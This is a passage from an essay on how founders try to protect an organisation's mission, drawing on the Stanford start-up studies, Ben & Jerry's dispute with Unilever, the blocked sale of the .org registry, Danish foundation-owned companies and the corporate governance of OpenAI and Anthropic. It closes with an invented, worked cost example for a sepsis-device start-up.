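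In the published paper, *The First Deal*, Hellmann and Wasserman attribute the link between equal splits and weaker investor interest to differences between the kinds of teams that choose equal and unequal splits, not to the split itself. Forcing a team to negotiate for a month might therefore change little.

Founders may put off discussing shares and discussing purpose for the same reason. OpenAI's founders did not seriously discuss who would own and run a for-profit company until 2017, almost two years after they started, and by then each of them had something to lose. Hellmann's separate research on start-ups in British Columbia found that founders' relative stakes usually change when a company raises outside money, which suggests that investors often reopen the question if the founders have not settled it.

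### What happened when firms changed their founders' model

Researchers at Stanford came closer to measuring what happens when an organisation abandons its founders' understanding. In the mid-1990s they began interviewing the founders and chief executives of Silicon Valley technology firms that had at least ten employees and were mostly no more than ten years old. They asked founders whether they had started with a particular model for the organisation, and asked the current chief executives a similar question about the present.

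The researchers sorted the answers by what would tie employees to the firm (love, work or money), how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. In the "commitment" model, for instance, founders wanted a family-like bond, hired people who fitted the culture and relied on colleagues to keep one another in line. The researchers counted the model as changed if the chief executive's answers differed from the founder's.

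Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, compared these changes with staff turnover at 93 firms between 1991 and 1995. Their simplest equation, which uses the square root of the turnover rate, implies turnover of about 7 percent a year in a firm that kept its founder's model and about 21 percent in one that changed it in all three respects. The article reports a difference of only 3.9 percentage points because it subtracts one square root from the other and squares the result, instead of squaring each before subtracting. The extra departures were mostly among the most senior employees, who the researchers thought had become disenchanted.

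They could not date the changes in the model, so in some firms the departures may have come before the changes. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reduced this problem by looking only at what happened after the interviews. It followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while hiring an outsider as chief executive did not raise it appreciably. Neither change had a significant effect on whether a firm went public. Among the 42 firms that went public, the market value of those that had changed the model under existing leaders then grew about 5 percent a month more slowly.

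The estimate for failure is imprecise because so few firms failed, and its margin of error runs from an increase of about a fifth to a ninefold increase. A hidden weakness might also have caused a firm both to change its model and to fail, though the researchers looked for such causes and found little. Founders described their original plans from memory, sometimes years later.

The study also measured how founders meant to treat employees, which is only part of what most of them saw as the organisation's purpose. Hannan and colleagues draw on an older theory that ranks mission as the hardest feature of an organisation to change, ahead of its form of authority and its technology. If the theory is right, changing the mission might do more damage than changing the employment model. But they did not test this, and employees who care mainly about pay and colleagues might not mind a new mission.

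The Stanford results help explain why long-serving staff left several of the organisations when leaders redefined the work, as some did at the Ethereum Foundation in 2026. The results fit OpenAI in 2023 badly. Its directors removed a chief executive without changing the employment model, which should have been less dangerous, yet almost all the staff threatened to leave. A rival had offered every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay, which seldom happened at the Stanford firms, and the staff were also about to sell shares.

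### Why famous disputes are a biased sample

The eight cases are well known, usually because they ended in a lawsuit, a split or a very large sum of money, so it is easy to mistake a common feature of start-ups for a cause of disputes. If nine in ten founding teams left their purpose vague, about seven of any eight disputes would involve a vague purpose even if vagueness had no effect. To show that it matters, a researcher would need to compare how often founders with a vague purpose and founders with a precise one have disputes. Hellmann and Wasserman found that more than four in ten teams settled their shares within a day, which suggests how common informality is, and few of those teams can have ended up in the news.

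Value also affects which disputes people hear about. Two founders who disagree about a project worth nothing can stop, and no journalist will write about it. The cases leave out these failures, so they overstate how often success leads to conflict. The Stanford and Wasserman samples have less of this bias, but they also omit firms that died very early or declined to take part.

The public can also learn more about some of the famous cases than others. Lawsuits exposed private notes from OpenAI and internal strategy papers from eBay. The best evidence therefore comes from relationships that had broken down completely, and lawyers selected much of it to support their side. Settlements often limit what else becomes known. craigslist and eBay kept the price they agreed secret, as did Bootstrap and the former Zcash staff, and TIGR and HGS promised not to criticise each other.

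Understandings that hold leave even less of a record. A director who talks a chief executive out of a deal has no reason to announce it, and founders who renegotiate amicably may never write anything down. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked the company to delay a model and met no resistance, but the public learned of this only because Musk had sued and the committee's chairman had to testify.

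## Governance designs meant to outlast the founders

Founders who do not want to rely on trust can build protections for their mission into the organisation. The eight cases include seven such devices, but most of the cases are too recent to show how a device works after the founders have gone. Three useful tests come from outside these cases: the board of an ice cream company, the registry for .org internet addresses, and Danish foundation-owned companies.

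### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause states in the charter what an organisation is for. In a company, it mainly allows directors to turn down money. When an ordinary Delaware company is up for sale, the Revlon duty requires its directors to seek the best price for stockholders. In 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, became the first to consider how that duty applies to a public benefit corporation (PBC). He exempted the directors from it, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). A PBC's board should therefore be able to accept a lower bid from a buyer who will keep the mission. craigslist's founders had no such clause when they lost a case in the same court in 2010.

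These clauses are weak because they give permission without imposing an obligation, and because a broad purpose fits almost any decision. A narrow purpose is easier to police. For example, the trustees who control the Hershey chocolate company have to fund a school, and anyone can see whether the money arrives. But founders have to choose a narrow purpose before they know what the organisation will become.

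### Special shares

The value of a special share depends on which matters it covers. OpenAI's foundation can refuse a sale of the company, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had no such veto before the share offering. The Trust was entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*), which gave it time to object in public but not to stop them.

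The holder of a special share can also fail by giving it up or adopting management's views. Neither company's special share has yet faced an open contest, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

### Mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, which Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in Vermont in 1978, has the longest record of directors who guard a company's mission, choose their own successors and can overrule investors. The company was known for supporting progressive causes, but by 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an 11-member board with two Unilever directors and nine independent directors who elected one another.

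Unilever appointed the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's and controlled its finance and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought damaged it. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. By the directors' account, they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

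In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the directors objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The chief executive added, against the directors' wishes, that the ice cream would still be sold in Israel under a different arrangement. That would be hard to do while leaving the West Bank, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued.

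Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever that July and settled in December. They sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored the company's statements on Gaza, which Unilever denied.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026. According to Ben & Jerry’s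 Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the merger agreement had barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless most of the independent directors asked for it in writing, but Magnum changed the qualifications for the job instead.

The former directors challenged this, but on 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke it, but that right belonged to the company, and the company's owner appointed the person who ran it. Castel let the directors continue to challenge the new eligibility rules on their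 own behalf.

Days later the company appointed three new independent directors with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and economic equity, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports. Cohen argued that the company had added them improperly and was undermining the independence of its mission. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports.

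### Do guardians do too much or too little?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, conclude from this history that guardians can cause "double trouble" by hurting investors and defeating their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever a great deal, yet the licensee they wanted to drop gained permanent rights. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did much the same in 2023. It nearly destroyed the investors' stake, yet Sam Altman returned and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left. In their view, such failures happen because guardians answer to nobody and because nobody can measure a broad social mission well enough to reward them for achieving it. They expect few other companies to appoint guardians whom investors cannot remove.

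Part of their evidence on harm to investors is weak. They report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in July 2021, but Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and one headline they cite blames rising commodity prices. Another headline links the chief executive's departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

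The evidence that the guardians defeated their own mission is stronger, but it could also suggest that the directors had too little power, because Unilever gave the licensee his permanent rights over their objections. The directors also obtained Unilever's promise in the settlement of $5 million for human rights groups and, after an amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

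Most critics worry that guardians will do too little. An unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Fried and Reiter discuss, calls employees with equity "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission. It concludes that "amoral drift" towards profit may be inevitable. Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund describe the tensions between Altman and OpenAI's directors in a 2025 *Columbia Law Review* article, but Eldar and Orberg cite their work for the more hopeful view that a long-term purpose can guide nonprofit-controlled companies.

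The two worries are compatible. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, but employees with equity forced them to reverse the decision. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will try anything similar soon, because rivals have caught up, engineers could take a halted project elsewhere, and the directors' foundation gains when the business does well. They think the danger of overreach will grow over decades, as unknown successors take over.

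Three companies are too few to settle whether these designs make crises more likely. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for about 25 years, OpenAI has had both guardians and investors for seven, and Anthropic for three. Together they had two crises in about 35 years. If crises occurred at random and at a constant rate, that record would be consistent with a rate anywhere from one every five years to one every 145 years per company. There is also no comparison group. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis, which is plausible, but such directors also dismiss popular chief executives and provoke boycotts.

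Their choice of cases matters too. They count only companies that had investors and whose missions conflicted sharply with profit from the start, which leaves out Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. But they include Ben & Jerry's, which fits that description poorly, since they also say that nobody in 2000 would have imagined a fight over Israel.

The cases better support a narrower claim, that the directors of both companies had more formal power than practical power. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a decision but did not control the staff or licences needed to carry it out. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the employees.

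### Companies that foundations own

Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and many other large Danish companies belong to foundations whose boards investors cannot replace. According to Eldar and Orberg, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found in 2021 that Danish foundation-owned companies performed strongly. Standard theory predicts that such companies should do badly, because their directors have little personal incentive to perform and foundations can find it hard to raise capital.

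This finding shows that a company can prosper under owners who answer to no shareholders. It is much weaker evidence on whether a foundation will give up profit for a mission, because most of these foundations rarely have to. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated objectives are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes. It needs dividends to pay for all but the first, so its interests are close to those of other shareholders. Eldar and Orberg argue that a company of this kind maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do.

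The performance of foundation-owned companies is also hard to attribute to their ownership, because many of the best-known ones in Europe have strong consumer brands or drug patents, which might keep profits steady under any owner. Comparing survival rates especially favours foundation ownership, because many companies disappear when a competitor buys them and a foundation can refuse to sell. For founders who want to protect a technology from misuse, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's are closer comparisons than Novo Nordisk, even though their records are less encouraging.

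### Investor overrides

An override lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. Investors may pay more for a company if they know they can end a costly experiment, and guardians may act more carefully if they know they can be removed. Anthropic adopted an override in 2023. It also required, for some board decisions, either the approval of a director elected by certain investors or the votes of 61 percent of directors. The Trust could elect four of the seven directors, or 57 percent, so its directors could not make those decisions alone.

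Fried and Reiter think investors would probably leave the guardians alone if humanity were truly at risk, partly from fear of public criticism. But investors would first have to agree that the danger was real, and founders appoint guardians because they do not trust investors to make that judgment.

The effect of an override depends largely on who holds it. Fried and Reiter argued that the override protects investors, but they wrote before Anthropic's share offering gave it to the founders and employees acting together, so their argument no longer fits the company well. No company is publicly known to have used an override against its guardians.

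### Outside consent and the .org registry

Since 2003 the nonprofit Public Interest Registry (PIR) has run the registry, or master list, of internet addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. PIR's parent, the Internet Society, is also a nonprofit. In November 2019 it agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion, according to Murphy (2020), *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*.

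PIR's nonprofit form did not prevent this, because its parent, the Internet Society, was the seller and had a reason to sell. PIR had passed more than $48 million to the Internet Society in 2018. The sale would have left the Internet Society with an endowment of $1 billion, and spending 5 percent of that a year would have produced about $50 million, much the same income but from a diversified fund instead of one business. The .org registry would have become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan due in five years, an amount equal to more than seven years of the surplus it had been passing on.

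Under its contract, PIR needed written consent from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, for a change of control, and ICANN could not withhold that consent unreasonably. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) records about 30 board briefings, five extensions of the deadline and three rounds of questions. More than 800 nonprofits signed a letter on the sale. Marc Rotenberg, a founding director of PIR, called the secrecy "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).

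On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse consent to Ethos Capital's takeover of PIR, which ran the .org registry. He had no direct power over PIR, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, but he supervised ICANN, a California nonprofit. In *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020), he relied on the purposes in ICANN's own articles and the commitments PIR had made when it won the contract in 2002. He also complained that Ethos had not identified the new services that were supposed to repay the loan financing the deal. The next day ICANN agreed to a final extension of its review, and on 30 April it refused consent.

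ICANN gave the debt and the loss of nonprofit status as its main reasons, and it might have refused anyway. But Domain Name Wire pointed out that Becerra, unlike the other opponents, had "teeth". ICANN had to consider that he might take action against it beyond this deal.

The consent clause succeeded because its holder was a separate organisation, gained nothing from the sale and answered to a public official. It could easily have failed. In 2019 ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices, although more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and only six supported it. The holder must also act reasonably, so it could be sued if it refuses consent. Ethos said the decision "sets a dangerous precedent", and the Internet Society's chief executive, Andrew Sullivan, complained that ICANN had taken far too long (CircleID, *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital*,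 2020).

### Dated promises

Only two claims survived in full when Castel narrowed the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit, and both concerned money. The directors allege that Unilever failed to make a $2.5 million payment and the annual payments for the almond farmers. The court can decide these claims from sums and dates, without interpreting the social mission. Castel also ruled that the directors could sue over the payments on their own behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Unilever and Magnum had agreed that the two claims could go ahead for now, so their survival is limited evidence that payment terms are easier to enforce than a social mission.

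A vague condition can undo a specific commitment. Mittal was to choose the human rights groups that would receive Unilever's $5 million, but Unilever could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected her first choices, and in 2024 an arbitrator found that decision reasonable.

Some protections also expire, and the merger agreement guaranteed Ben & Jerry's charitable giving for only ten years. The giving continued voluntarily after 2010, and by 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever stopped the funding that June, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation believes the original agreement still protects its funding, and in July 2026 it said its operations were at risk. Magnum insisted that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding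 restored*), but a month later it signalled that it meant to replace the foundation.

### Open licences

Wikipedia's Spanish contributors, the minority in Ethereum's 2016 split and the Zcash wallet's developers all relied on open licences. Such a licence works without a judge, guardian or regulator, and in practice the owner cannot take back copies that people already have.

But a licence covers only what the organisation has released, and the owner can usually keep the next version private. Open licences therefore protect a project best when it consists mainly of code or text that volunteers can continue without much money. They also help people the founders did not have in mind, such as the Zcash staff who wanted to buy the wallet cheaply from a charity.

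### One founding team, clause by clause

Suppose Ana, Dev and Ruth have invented a cheap device that detects sepsis from a drop of blood. They agree that public clinics in poor countries should always be able to buy it near cost and that the company will publish all its accuracy studies, including those with poor results. Investors offer $20 million for a fifth of the company, which values it at $80 million before the investment. The founders hope it will eventually be worth $500 million. All the figures below are invented, apart from the length of ICANN's review.

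The founders start by forming a public benefit corporation and naming its clinics and studies in the charter. This costs almost nothing until they sell the company. If one buyer then offers $500 million and plans to drop the clinics, while another offers $450 million and will keep them, the directors may take the lower bid, which would cost the shareholders $50 million.

Next the founders give a special share to a purpose trust, which must consent to any sale, change of purpose or exclusive licence of the patents. Trustees and lawyers cost $100,000 a year. The investors dislike the veto and cut their pre-money valuation of the company by a tenth, to $72 million. Their $20 million buys 21.7 percent of the company (20/92) instead of 20 percent. If the company sells for $500 million, the extra 1.7 points cost the founders about $8.7 million.

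The trust elects two of the five directors. The founders choose one trustee, a university chooses another and an association of clinics chooses the third, so the trustees do not choose their own successors. The founders write the directors' terms and qualifications into the charter and require the trust's consent to change them, so that a new owner cannot change them alone, as Magnum did. The two directors elected by the trust can hold back a product for 90 days while an outside laboratory tests it. If the product would earn $1 million a month, each 90-day delay would cost about $3 million.

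The investors ask for a way to override the trust. Ana suggests letting holders of 80 percent of the shares not owned by founders and employees abolish it, so that the company cannot remove its own overseers. But investors own only about a fifth of the company, so holders of about 17 percent of all the shares could then abolish the trust. The founders therefore require two votes a year apart, each with separate approval from the investors and from the founders and employees. If this halves the investors' discount, the founders' loss at a $500 million sale falls from $8.7 million to $4.2 million, but the trust becomes vulnerable whenever staff and investors agree to abolish it.

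The founders also sign a contract with a medical charity that can sue in its own name, and set aside $500,000 for its legal costs. The charity must approve any sale. ICANN took five and a half months to decide on the proposed sale of the .org registry. At 5 percent interest, a delay of that length on a $500 million sale would cost the shareholders about $11.5 million. The founders give the charity 60 days, which reduces the cost to about $4 million but leaves it less time to investigate the buyer.

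In the same contract, the founders promise to sell to clinics in poor countries at no more than 10 percent above cost for ten years, and to publish each study within 12 months. The company owes the charity $50,000 for each month a study is late. If clinics buy 20,000 devices a year at $150 less than they would otherwise pay, the price promise costs the company $3 million a year. The founders also cannot raise the price above that limit in a bad year. They schedule a review after five years, because the right waiting period for publication may change as much as it did in genomics.

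Finally, they release the device's software under an open licence. Competitors can use it, and a buyer will pay less for code that the staff could take elsewhere. The software is of little use without the patented chemistry, so they add a second licence that lets anyone make the device for poor clinics if the company stops supplying them. This costs the company nothing while it keeps supplying the clinics, although a buyer who plans to drop them will offer less. If the founders could adopt only two of the seven protections, the charity's right to sue and the clinic licence would be good choices, because neither depends on later directors sharing their views.
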